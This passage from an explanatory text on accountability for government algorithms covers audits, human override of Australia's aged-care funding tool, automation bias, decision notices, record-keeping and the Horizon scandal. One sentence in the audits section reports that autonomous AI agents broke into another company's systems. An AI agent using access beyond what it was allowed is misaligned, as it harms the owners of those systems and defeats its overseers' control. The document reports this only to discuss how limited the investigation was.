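*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Deborah Raji and colleagues, sets out the best-known procedure for internal audits. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The team works out what the system is for and whom it might harm, maps the people involved, collects design documents, tests the system, and considers what to change and whether the organisation should release it. Because this audit takes place before release, it can prevent harm that an audit of a system in use would find only after people had been affected. But the team needs the engineers' cooperation, and it works for the organisation whose product it may have to criticise.

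*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a "criterion audit" modelled on financial audits. A trained and accredited auditor checks the system against public criteria, decides whether it passes, and discloses at least part of the results. The auditor must have no contract with the audited organisation or, if the organisation pays for the audit, must follow strict rules on conflicts of interest. The auditor can test the system directly or verify evidence of the organisation's own tests. The second approach is cheaper for large systems, but makes it easier to approve them without examining them properly.

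Investors can compare companies' accounts because accountants share detailed standards. Auditors of programs that make decisions about people have no such shared standards, so a pass may mean little. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls inadequate audits that give false assurance "audit-washing". It recounts that Google once submitted a privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals. A criterion audit avoids that problem, but an auditor must be able to verify its criteria. An auditor could readily check that "every bill states the reason for the debt", but would find it very hard to pass or fail a program on whether it "interprets hardship fairly".

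The audited organisation can also limit the questions an audit covers. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Journalists don't need permission, so they avoid such conditions, but they usually get less access. ProPublica, for example, had COMPAS scores and court records but not the formula that produced the scores.

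Most auditors cannot force anyone to fix what they find. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors published an 89-page report that was often severely critical. Rashad Robinson, whose organisation had pressed for the audit, called it "a road map without a vehicle". Facebook said it would adopt more of the auditors' proposals but would not make "every change they call for".

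Ombudsmen and public auditors usually can't order changes, but they can check later whether their recommendations were followed. The New York State Comptroller, for example, followed up on a 2023 audit of how New York City governs its use of AI. The city had only partly carried out the recommendations, and it relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State New York, August 2026).

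Before an audit begins, an agency that wants it to have consequences can sign a contract that lets the auditor add questions and publish without approval. It can also name an official who must accept or reject each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, and give someone outside the programme the power to suspend bills in the meantime. When the auditor returns, she should test new cases, because a programmer given a list of 20 wrong bills may fix only those 20.

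## Arranging human review and override

An audit covers many decisions at once and may take months to change anything. The night porter needs someone who can review his bill this week and cancel it if it is wrong. This power to replace the program's result is called an override, and an agency can arrange it in four main ways.

| Arrangement | In the repayment judge | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
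| A person decides with the program's advice | A referee reads the file and sees a suggested result | She follows bad suggestions or rejects good ones |
| A person approves each result | The program drafts the bill and a referee signs it | She signs without reading |
| A person reviews on request | The program sends the bill, and a referee looks at it if the porter objects | People who are ill, busy or afraid do not object |
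| Nobody may change the result | Officials may correct the input facts, but the result stands | A case that the rule did not foresee has no remedy |

The AI arbitrator uses the second arrangement. The fourth may be unlawful where a statute requires an official to use discretion, but Australia adopted something close to it for older people's home care.

### Australia's aged-care algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the level of government funding that an older Australian gets for help at home. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based. An assessor visits or phones the person and fills in a form called the Integrated Assessment Tool, which includes up to 11 clinical tests. A second official, the assessment delegate, then makes the formal decision but cannot change the funding level.

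Senators asked the health department what the delegate was for. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, an official replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the form properly. The assessor can also type notes in free-text boxes, but the algorithm doesn't read them, so they only help her write a support plan.

In Senate Hansard's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026), Senator David Pocock described a woman in her seventies, whom he called Donna, who had stopped eating properly, got lost in her own neighbourhood and ended up in hospital. He said the algorithm gave her the lowest level of funding, worth less than two hours of care a week, so the hospital could not safely send her home. This is one case, told by a supporter of the bill, but it shows the kind of result an assessor cannot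 correct even when every answer on the form is true.

Assessors could override the Integrated Assessment Tool during its early trials. Officials told the Senate that the government removed this power through the 2024–25 budget process. Guidance in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) still allows assessors to depart from the tool to recommend short-term programmes or residential care, but not to move anyone from one level of ongoing home support to another.

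The same documents include the consulting firm Taylor Fry's review of data from the 2023 trial, which covered 22,002 assessments. The firm called it prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly affected funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Senator Anne Ruston said the department had since confirmed that the algorithm was not part of the live trial. Officials had developed and tested it internally.

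The legal source of the ban on overrides caused confusion. In his *Senate Speech* (2026), Senator Paul Scarr said that he had found the ban in a user guide and that the rule cited there did not mention overrides. The department holds that the Act requires delegates to set the level by the method in the rules. On that reading, delegates have no power to use any other method, so the rules don't need to mention overrides.

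### What the reviews and the Ombudsman found

People can ask for a review of the decision. They had made 989 requests by early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The department had finalised 606 of the 989, upholding 92 decisions and changing 132. Most of the other finalised requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing.

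The department changed 59 percent of the decisions that it either upheld or changed, but 22 percent of all the decisions it finalised. People with surprising results are more likely to ask for a review, so neither figure is the tool's error rate. The small number of requests is not reassuring either, as Michigan's unappealed fraud findings showed.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) warned agencies about this kind of arrangement two months before it began, and argued that they must be willing to check automated decisions. In a report on the assessment tool dated 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the report. Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and the department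 had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, one on explanations and review and the other on independent monitoring. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts would be able to reproduce the results.

The Ombudsman criticized the lack of a remedy for wrong results and recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically right or estimate how many were wrong, but the criticism holds even if errors are rare.

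### Why the government resists a general override

The government's main argument is that under the old system, people with similar needs got different amounts of care depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors had wide discretion, and officials approved 20 to 25 percent of packages at the highest level nationally but up to 60 percent in some jurisdictions. Senator Penny Allman-Payne objected that these figures do not establish inconsistency, because one place may have more people with complex needs. The department could test whether assessors disagree by sending two of them separately to the same 200 people. If they often disagreed, the government would have a strong case against unlimited discretion, but not yet a case for this algorithm, which could be consistently wrong.

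The other argument against a general override is its cost. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae said that it would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these figures unsubstantiated. Even if they are right, the reason could be that assessors are too generous or that the algorithm gives people less than they need. Only an independent assessment of a sample of cases could distinguish between these explanations.

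On 2 July the Senate voted 32 to 20 to pass a bill that would let assessors override the tool, require decision notices to explain its role, and allow anyone assessed since November 2025 to seek a fresh assessment. The government opposed the bill and promised a narrower route, under which a delegate who thinks the tool has missed something about a complex case will be able to escalate it to the head of the department, who may change the result. The government expects this to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee again called for a law allowing assessors to override the tool.

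The narrower route would give Donna a remedy if her delegate used it. Whether it works depends on how long an escalation takes and how strictly the department defines an exceptional case. Until it is available, delegates can return a form that contains errors, but an assessor who thinks the answers are right and the result is wrong can only accept the result or adjust the answers to change it. Adjusting the answers is worse for an auditor, because the log will show slightly different disabilities and no record that the assessor disagreed. Officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results.

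### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Restoring an override does not ensure that officials will use it well. Suppose a program gets a share *e* of yes-or-no cases wrong. A reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors, but also changes a share *f* of the correct results. The error rate after her review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Human review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right, which depends partly on how often the program is wrong. Suppose the program gets 50 of 1,000 files wrong. If the reviewer corrects 30 of those but wrongly overrides 38 of the other 950 (4 percent), the number of errors rises from 50 to 58. If the program had got 200 files wrong, a reviewer with the same rates of correction and wrongful override would have reduced the errors to 112.

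Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice and stop looking for contrary evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users missed the event 41 percent of the time, while students without an aid missed it 3 percent of the time. When the aid wrongly prompted its users to act, most did, although the gauges showed that the prompt was mistaken.

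Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, however, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A reviewer who questions a program's adverse findings except when they concern foreigners will add to its bias while appearing to use independent judgement.

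### When officials depart from a score

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The law also recommended release without a cash payment for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override this recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which widened the racial gap across the state.

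Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores changed sentences but produced no detectable fall in reoffending. One reason is that judges were lenient to young defendants, who scored as high-risk largely because of their age. This leniency isn't obviously a mistake, because the score measured only risk, and many judges also consider young people less to blame for what they do. Evaluators who count every departure from a program's recommendation as an error assume that the program's target is the whole purpose of the decision.

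It is easier to tell whether overrides help when the purpose is narrower. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared bail judges' overrides with what the algorithm alone would have achieved. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better, and they seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic recent events. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li similarly found that, at 15 companies that used a job test, managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner.

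The best evidence that human review can help comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. A software fault caused the county's family-scoring program to show staff some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. Another study of the hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), estimated that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The gap was 9 points when staff made the decisions.

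The hotline staff had information that was independent of the score. Many of the bail judges presumably did too, since they could see the defendant, but what they saw often misled them. An agency therefore has to check whether its reviewers' extra information predicts anything.

### Advice from a language model

A language model gives the reviewer an argument as well as a result, so its mistakes can be more persuasive. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors, who scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output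 critically. The trial was small, and it tested only how well doctors resist bad advice. Its results can't be used to estimate how often doctors get bad advice, because the researchers planted far more errors than a current model would make.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race in up to 90 percent of cases. Some followed the recommendations even though they considered them poor. An employer relying on these participants to catch a biased screening program would have had almost no protection.

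### When a human step counts in law

The law often treats a decision differently if a person took part in it, which gives agencies a reason to add a person's signature. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

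Whether the rule applies then depends on the meaning of "solely". Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. Australia's delegates, who can't change a funding level, would fail this test if the GDPR applied to them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had used software to detect fraud and dismiss drivers. Uber said that its staff reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic.

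The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, neither company would have owed her the protections of Article 22, because SCHUFA would only have supplied a number and a person at the bank would have made the decision. If referees almost always follow the repayment judge's recommendation, the agency should expect a European court to ask what the referees contributed to the decisions.

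In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to it. It would leave the meaning of "solely" largely to the courts.

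Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person and allow her to put her case, contest the result and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. If a claimant mentions his health in a letter about hardship, as the porter may well do, a British repayment judge could fall under these stricter limits. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

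These definitions establish whether a reviewer took a real part in the decision, but they do not require evidence that she improves it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Such policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty program, and the reviewer gets the blame when it fails. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and that the public then review both. This standard is demanding for a small agency, but the agency could produce much of the evidence cheaply in a parallel run.

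### Conditions under which review can work

Referees need enough time with each file to be able to disagree with the program. Reviewing 10,000 draft bills at three minutes each takes 500 hours, but three minutes is only enough to check a name and a sum. At 20 minutes each, the review takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for two people. An agency that does not have the staff for this should send referees fewer files, such as those where the program's result depends on hardship, instead of asking them to skim every file.

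She also needs information that the program lacks. If she sees only the database fields the program used, she can repeat its calculation but has little basis for disagreeing. A referee who phones the porter can learn that he spends $200 a month on insulin. The agency should also ask her to record her own view of some files before it shows her the program's draft. Comparing those files with the rest will show how much the draft influences her.

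A referee's authority has to cover the result as well as the input facts. If one kind of error is much worse than the other, the agency can limit that authority in one direction. For example, it can let a referee cancel a bill on her own but require a colleague's agreement to issue one against the program's recommendation.

The rate of overrides cannot by itself show whether review works. If referees change 1 percent of drafts, the program may be excellent or the referees may have stopped reading. Airports test for this problem by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto baggage inspectors' X-ray screens. An agency could slip 50 drafts that it knows to be wrong into a referee's ordinary work, and stop them from going out if she signs them. If she catches 20, her true rate of catching such drafts is probably between about 25 and 50 percent. A lawyer should also decide a random sample of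 the overridden files, without knowing what the program or the referee decided, to see whether more than half of the overrides were right.

Finally, disagreeing must not be harder for the referee than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions and required some of them to correct any errors they found. Those participants accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. If a referee can approve a bill with one click but has to write a page to cancel it, and her manager counts the files she closes each day, she will learn to approve. The agency could ask for one sentence in either case and leave her override rate out of her performance review.

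The head of policy can also use those sentences. If referees cancel 40 bills because of the cost of medicine, the definition of hardship needs changing, because other people with the same costs will have had a referee who did not think to ask about them.

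## Giving reasons, keeping records and answering for errors

The night porter can ask a referee to cancel his bill, but he can't make much of a case unless he knows how the agency arrived at it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that a state may not stop a person's welfare payments without first giving them its reasons and a hearing. To contest a decision, a person needs to be told what was decided and how to object, which facts the agency used, which rule it applied to them, and what would have changed the result.

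### A bad notice and a good one

Suppose the program bills the cleaner $630 because the "error source" field names her, and because her savings of $400 are above the $300 at which the specification stops recognising hardship. The agency could write to her like this:

> Following an automated review of your account, you owe $630 under the Overpayment Regulations. You do not meet the criteria for a waiver. Payment is due by 31 January. You have a right of appeal.

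She can't tell which criterion she failed, so she doesn't know whether to send a payslip, a bank statement or a letter from her landlord. A better notice would be:

> We paid you $90 a month too much from March to September, a total of $630. A computer program decided that you must repay it, and no official has looked at your case. You do not have to repay if we caused the mistake and you could not have known about it, but our records list you as the cause. You also do not have to repay if it would cause you hardship, which we define as having savings below $300. Your bank told us that you had $400 on 3 December. We did not look at your rent or your debts. If any of this is wrong, or we have missed something, you have until 31 January to phone or write to us. A referee who can cancel the bill will then look at your case, and we will not collect any money before she decides.

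This notice lets the cleaner dispute a fact, since she knows that a clerk mistyped her hours. It also lets her dispute the rule. Her adviser can see from the sentence about rent and debts that the agency has defined hardship by savings alone, which a court may find unlawful. The notice fits on one page, which matters because she gave up on the second page of her award letter.

Explaining a decision by saying what would have changed it has limits. *Transparency as design publicity* accepts that such explanations are practical when there are few variables, but only if people take for granted that the program's decisions are appropriate. The cleaner learns that $101 less in the bank would have saved her $630, and she may reasonably ask why. With a learned model that uses a hundred facts, thousands of small changes might each reverse the result, so the agency has to choose which to mention. It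 should choose facts that the person could show to be wrong. If a language model made the decision, the agency should test the model's stated reasons before putting them in a notice.

### Checking Californian notices against the rules

An agency that sends a million notices cannot have a lawyer read them all. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) describe a system they built to check whether the reason in a notice fits the rules of CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme.

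OpenAI's o1 language model first translates each provision of the state's manual into a logical formula, labelled with its section number. One formula, for example, makes a household ineligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. The model then translates the reason in the notice into the same vocabulary, and the system adds the facts of the case. A solver, a program that searches for contradictions, determines whether the rules, the facts, the reason and the outcome are consistent. If they aren't, it lists a small set of conflicting provisions.

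The researchers took 50 cases from California's public register of appeals, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. For each case they made a second version with the outcome reversed. For example, they paired a notice about excess income with a decision to approve. The solver classified about 98 percent of the 100 versions correctly. It was worse at identifying the provision at issue. On a scale where 1 means it listed all the right provisions and no others, its scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

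This test is much easier than the real task. Agencies seldom approve people for earning too much, but they often leave things out of notices, and an omission doesn't create a contradiction. The notice in the researchers' own worked example has this fault. In 2020 San Diego County ended a man's food aid, saying his gross income was above the limit for a household of one, and the system accepted this reason. At the hearing he testified that someone had told him his unemployment benefit would not count as income. The county had counted $2,678 a month, of which $1,950 was that benefit and $728 was wages from a part-time job. The wages alone were well below the ordinary limit of $1,354. The notice, at least as Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla reconstructed it from the hearing record, did not mention the one thing he disputed, which was the counting of his benefit as income.

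The county was right, because unemployment benefit does count. A fuller notice would not have saved his food aid, but he could have learned this from a letter instead of waiting ten weeks for a hearing while receiving aid he might have had to repay. An agency could use a solver to catch contradictions and a simple checklist to make sure every notice includes the amounts, their sources and the limit.

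### What the agency has to record

A notice can only contain what somebody recorded. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on explaining models, when many faults originate elsewhere, for instance in the purpose for which an organisation uses a model. They borrow from English administrative law, where a court can examine the whole process that led to an official's decision. A system is reviewable, in their sense, if the organisation keeps suitable records at each stage, from commissioning to later investigations. For the repayment judge these might be:

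| Stage | What to record | What a reviewer could then find out |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The reasons for automating, legal advice, the contract, and who signed each reading of the law | Whether anyone warned that the program might be unlawful |
| Building | The specification, the origin of the data, every version of the code or model, and all test results, including failures | Whether the agency knew of a fault before release |
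| Deciding | The facts as the program received them, its version and output, the notice, and what the referee did | Why the cleaner got a bill |
| Afterwards | Objections, refunds, audits and repairs | Who else the fault affected, and whether the agency paid them back |

The log has to store the facts themselves, not just a link to the database. If a clerk corrects the "error source" field in March, anyone who reruns January's decision on the current database will get a different result and may conclude that the program never made the mistake.

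Cobbe and colleagues distinguish several ways a process becomes opaque. A company may conceal details to protect its business. They cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how a program had calculated a rental subsidy because a third party owned the system. A more ordinary kind, which they call unwitting opacity, occurs when nobody thinks to write something down. Services Australia, for example, had no record of its own analysis when the law on benefit cancellations changed. Too much information can also hide what matters, whether or not anyone intends it to. The cleaner needs one page, an auditor needs files she can rerun, and a court needs to know who chose the $300 and under what power. Giving them all the complete log would meet none of these needs and would expose other people's debts and illnesses.

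### Proving which program made the decision

The agency that keeps the log could also alter it. Kroll and colleagues describe a way for an agency to prove that it made its decisions under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently. They call this property procedural regularity. Publishing the source code does not prove it, because the cleaner still could not tell whether the agency used that code in her case. Some rules also have to stay secret, because tax cheats could avoid an audit if they knew how the tax office chooses which returns to check.

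Suppose the agency keeps its savings limit secret so that nobody moves money out of an account to get below it. It could proceed as follows.

1. Before deciding any case, the agency takes the text of the program, *P*, and a long random number, *r*. It puts both through a hash function, *H*, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes the string *c* = *H*(*P*, *r*). This is a cryptographic commitment, and it works like a sealed envelope.
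2. When the cleaner's case comes up, the agency seals her facts, *x*, in the same way with a new random number, *s*. It publishes *d* = *H*(*x*, *s*) and gives her *x* and *s*, so that she can check what is in the envelope.
3. The agency runs the program on her facts and tells her the result, *y*.
4. It also gives her a zero-knowledge proof. This establishes that the agency knows a program and facts that match the two envelopes, and that this program, run on those facts, gives *y*.
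5. The cleaner's adviser checks the proof with ordinary software. He needs only *c*, *d* and *y*, and he learns nothing else about the program.

The agency cannot swap the program later, because with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second program that produces the same string. The random number protects the secret, because without it an outsider who had guessed the rest of the code could try limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on until the string matched.

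An agency can prove something about a program without revealing the program, and a standard example shows how such proofs can work. A woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour, without telling him which is red. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right in all 20 of 20 rounds would be about one in a million. Proofs about programs use algebra, but they too rely on checks that a false claim would almost certainly fail. They need far more computing than the program itself, which an agency can manage for a short list of rules but less easily for a large language model.

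Programs that make random choices need another step. Kroll and colleagues use the American diversity visa lottery as their example. If officials choose the random numbers, they can keep trying new ones until a friend wins. To prevent this, the government can commit to a secret number before entries close and combine it with a number drawn in public afterwards.

A proof that an agency ran the program it committed to, like a formal proof that code matches its specification, does not show that the rule is right or that the facts are true. Australia could have proved that it calculated every Robodebt average as its program prescribed. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of the visa lottery because a programming error had taken about 90 percent of the winners from the first two days of entries. If the department had committed to that program, it could still have proved that it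 ran the program as written.

The method therefore guards against an agency secretly departing from its program, which is a real danger but was not the fault in most of the scandals described so far. When a rule doesn't need to be secret, as with most benefits, the agency can give nearly the same assurance by publishing the code and the hash of each version. The cleaner's adviser can then run the program on her file.

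### Is inscrutability a choice?

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that organisations can be expected to account for the learned models they use, even though people often call such models black boxes. An organisation that puts a program into use has decided that it is good enough for some purpose, and must have had reasons for that decision. An examiner can ask for those reasons, and for the goals, design documents and test results behind them, without following every calculation. Aviation systems are very complex but still come with strong safety guarantees, because engineers design them to be checked. Kroll calls it malpractice for an organisation to apply machine learning to whatever data it has without asking what the results should capture.

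Kroll also doubts that explaining individual results is the remedy. Such explanations can be "just-so" stories, and they do not show how a program treats whole groups.

In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar expects models to become harder to explain as they grow, and perhaps impossible to explain in practice. He thinks we may not be able to expect an explanation for every prediction, although a model can be useful even when the explanation of it is wrong. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people who cannot understand a decision cannot meaningfully contest it, and that officials who cannot understand a model will not notice when it performs badly.

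These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Sarkar is concerned with single predictions and Kroll with the decision to use the model at all. A hospital could justify a program that reads X-rays by its results alone, but a benefits agency owes the cleaner a reason for her own bill, which good average results do not provide. Kroll therefore seems too dismissive of individual explanations, but he is right that the agency can choose whether to use the model. If a large model cannot provide a reason, the agency can use written rules or a formula with readable weights, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

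### When courts opened the formulas in Arkansas and Idaho

Two American cases support Kroll. In both, the program was simple, and the only reason people could not understand it was that nobody would show them how it worked. Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed, but in 2016 the state began setting the hours with a formula based on answers to a long assessment. Colin Lecher reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (The Verge, 2018) that the state cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, and that the assessor could not tell her why.

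Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation exposed several kinds of error. An assessor had recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated. The company that installed the formula had used a version that left out diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people incorrect hours, mostly too few. None of them could have discovered this from a letter. In 2018 a state judge ruled against the formula because the department had adopted it without proper public notice, not because of the errors.

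In Idaho, a formula set the yearly budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell, the state's Medicaid programme refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, until a federal court ordered it to in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because they contained mistakes and built the formula on the rest. The state's own tests had found differences between regions that it could not explain. In 2015 an appeals court upheld an order that stopped Idaho from cutting budgets without a proper explanation. The next year the trial judge held that the formula itself was so unreliable that it violated the participants' right to due process. This ruling went further than the one in Arkansas, because Idaho could not have complied just by sending better letters explaining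 the cuts.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office. From 1999 it often showed money missing from local branches. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, or prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. According to Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the system. That is over 50 a year, compared with about six a year before Horizon.

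A change in the law made these convictions easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly or that any fault had not affected the record. When the Law Commission consulted on changing this rule in 1995, the Post Office called it "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*. Parliament repealed section 69 in an Act of 1999. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

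A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption only with evidence of faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Seema Misra repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records before her trial, and she went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. The system's log of known errors came out only when 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

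The presumption has remained in force since the scandal. The Ministry of Justice sought views on it in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 in the House of Lords, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The government's standing objection was that a change could delay prosecutions because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence. Baroness Kidron replied that such pervasive evidence should not remain above the law, according to Parallel Parliament.

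In March Chakrabarti offered a narrower version. A court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the objection about delay, because prosecutors would have to prove reliability only when it was seriously in dispute. Lord Arbuthnot added that France, Germany and India all set stricter conditions than England, and that their courts still functioned. According to Parallel Parliament, he thought the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment.

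The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, has moved cautiously. According to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. They approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The drafts are meant to make lawyers comply with existing law on hearsay and computer output, and would leave the presumption in place. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the part of the rules on hearsay.

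Without waiting for reform, a benefits agency can give anyone who disputes its program's records the list of known faults and the log of any changes that staff or the vendor made to that person's file.

### Who answers for an error

Cobbe and colleagues use a model of accountability in which someone gives an account to a forum, such as a court, that can ask questions and impose consequences. Each person or body behind the cleaner's bill answers to a different forum:

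| Who | What they decided | Who can call them to account |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | To write "hardship" without a figure | Voters, and in some countries a constitutional court |
| Agency | To automate, and to set the limit at $300 | Courts, an ombudsman, the legislature |
| Vendor | How to write and test the code | Mainly the agency, through the contract |
| Official | To sign the bill without reading it | Her manager, and sometimes a court |

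The cleaner has no contract with the vendor and cannot question the programmer. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes four ways that responsibility gets lost, according to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Many people contribute to a program, so nobody seems to have caused the harm. People treat bugs as inevitable and stop asking who should have found them. They also blame the computer. Developers refuse to accept liability for their products.

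In Arkansas, responsibility was split among several parties: a researcher designed the formula, a company installed the wrong version, the department relied on the company, and an assessor with no power over the result delivered the news. The simplest answer is to make the agency responsible to the person affected for the whole result, whoever caused the error. The agency chose the vendor and can sue it afterwards, while the person affected cannot find out which of them made the mistake. The contract should therefore require the vendor to hand over its records of faults, correct errors by a fixed date and give evidence if a case goes to court. An agency that accepts a vendor's claim of trade secrecy when it signs the contract may later have to defend in court a formula it would rather not disclose, as Idaho did.

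### Legal duties in December 2026

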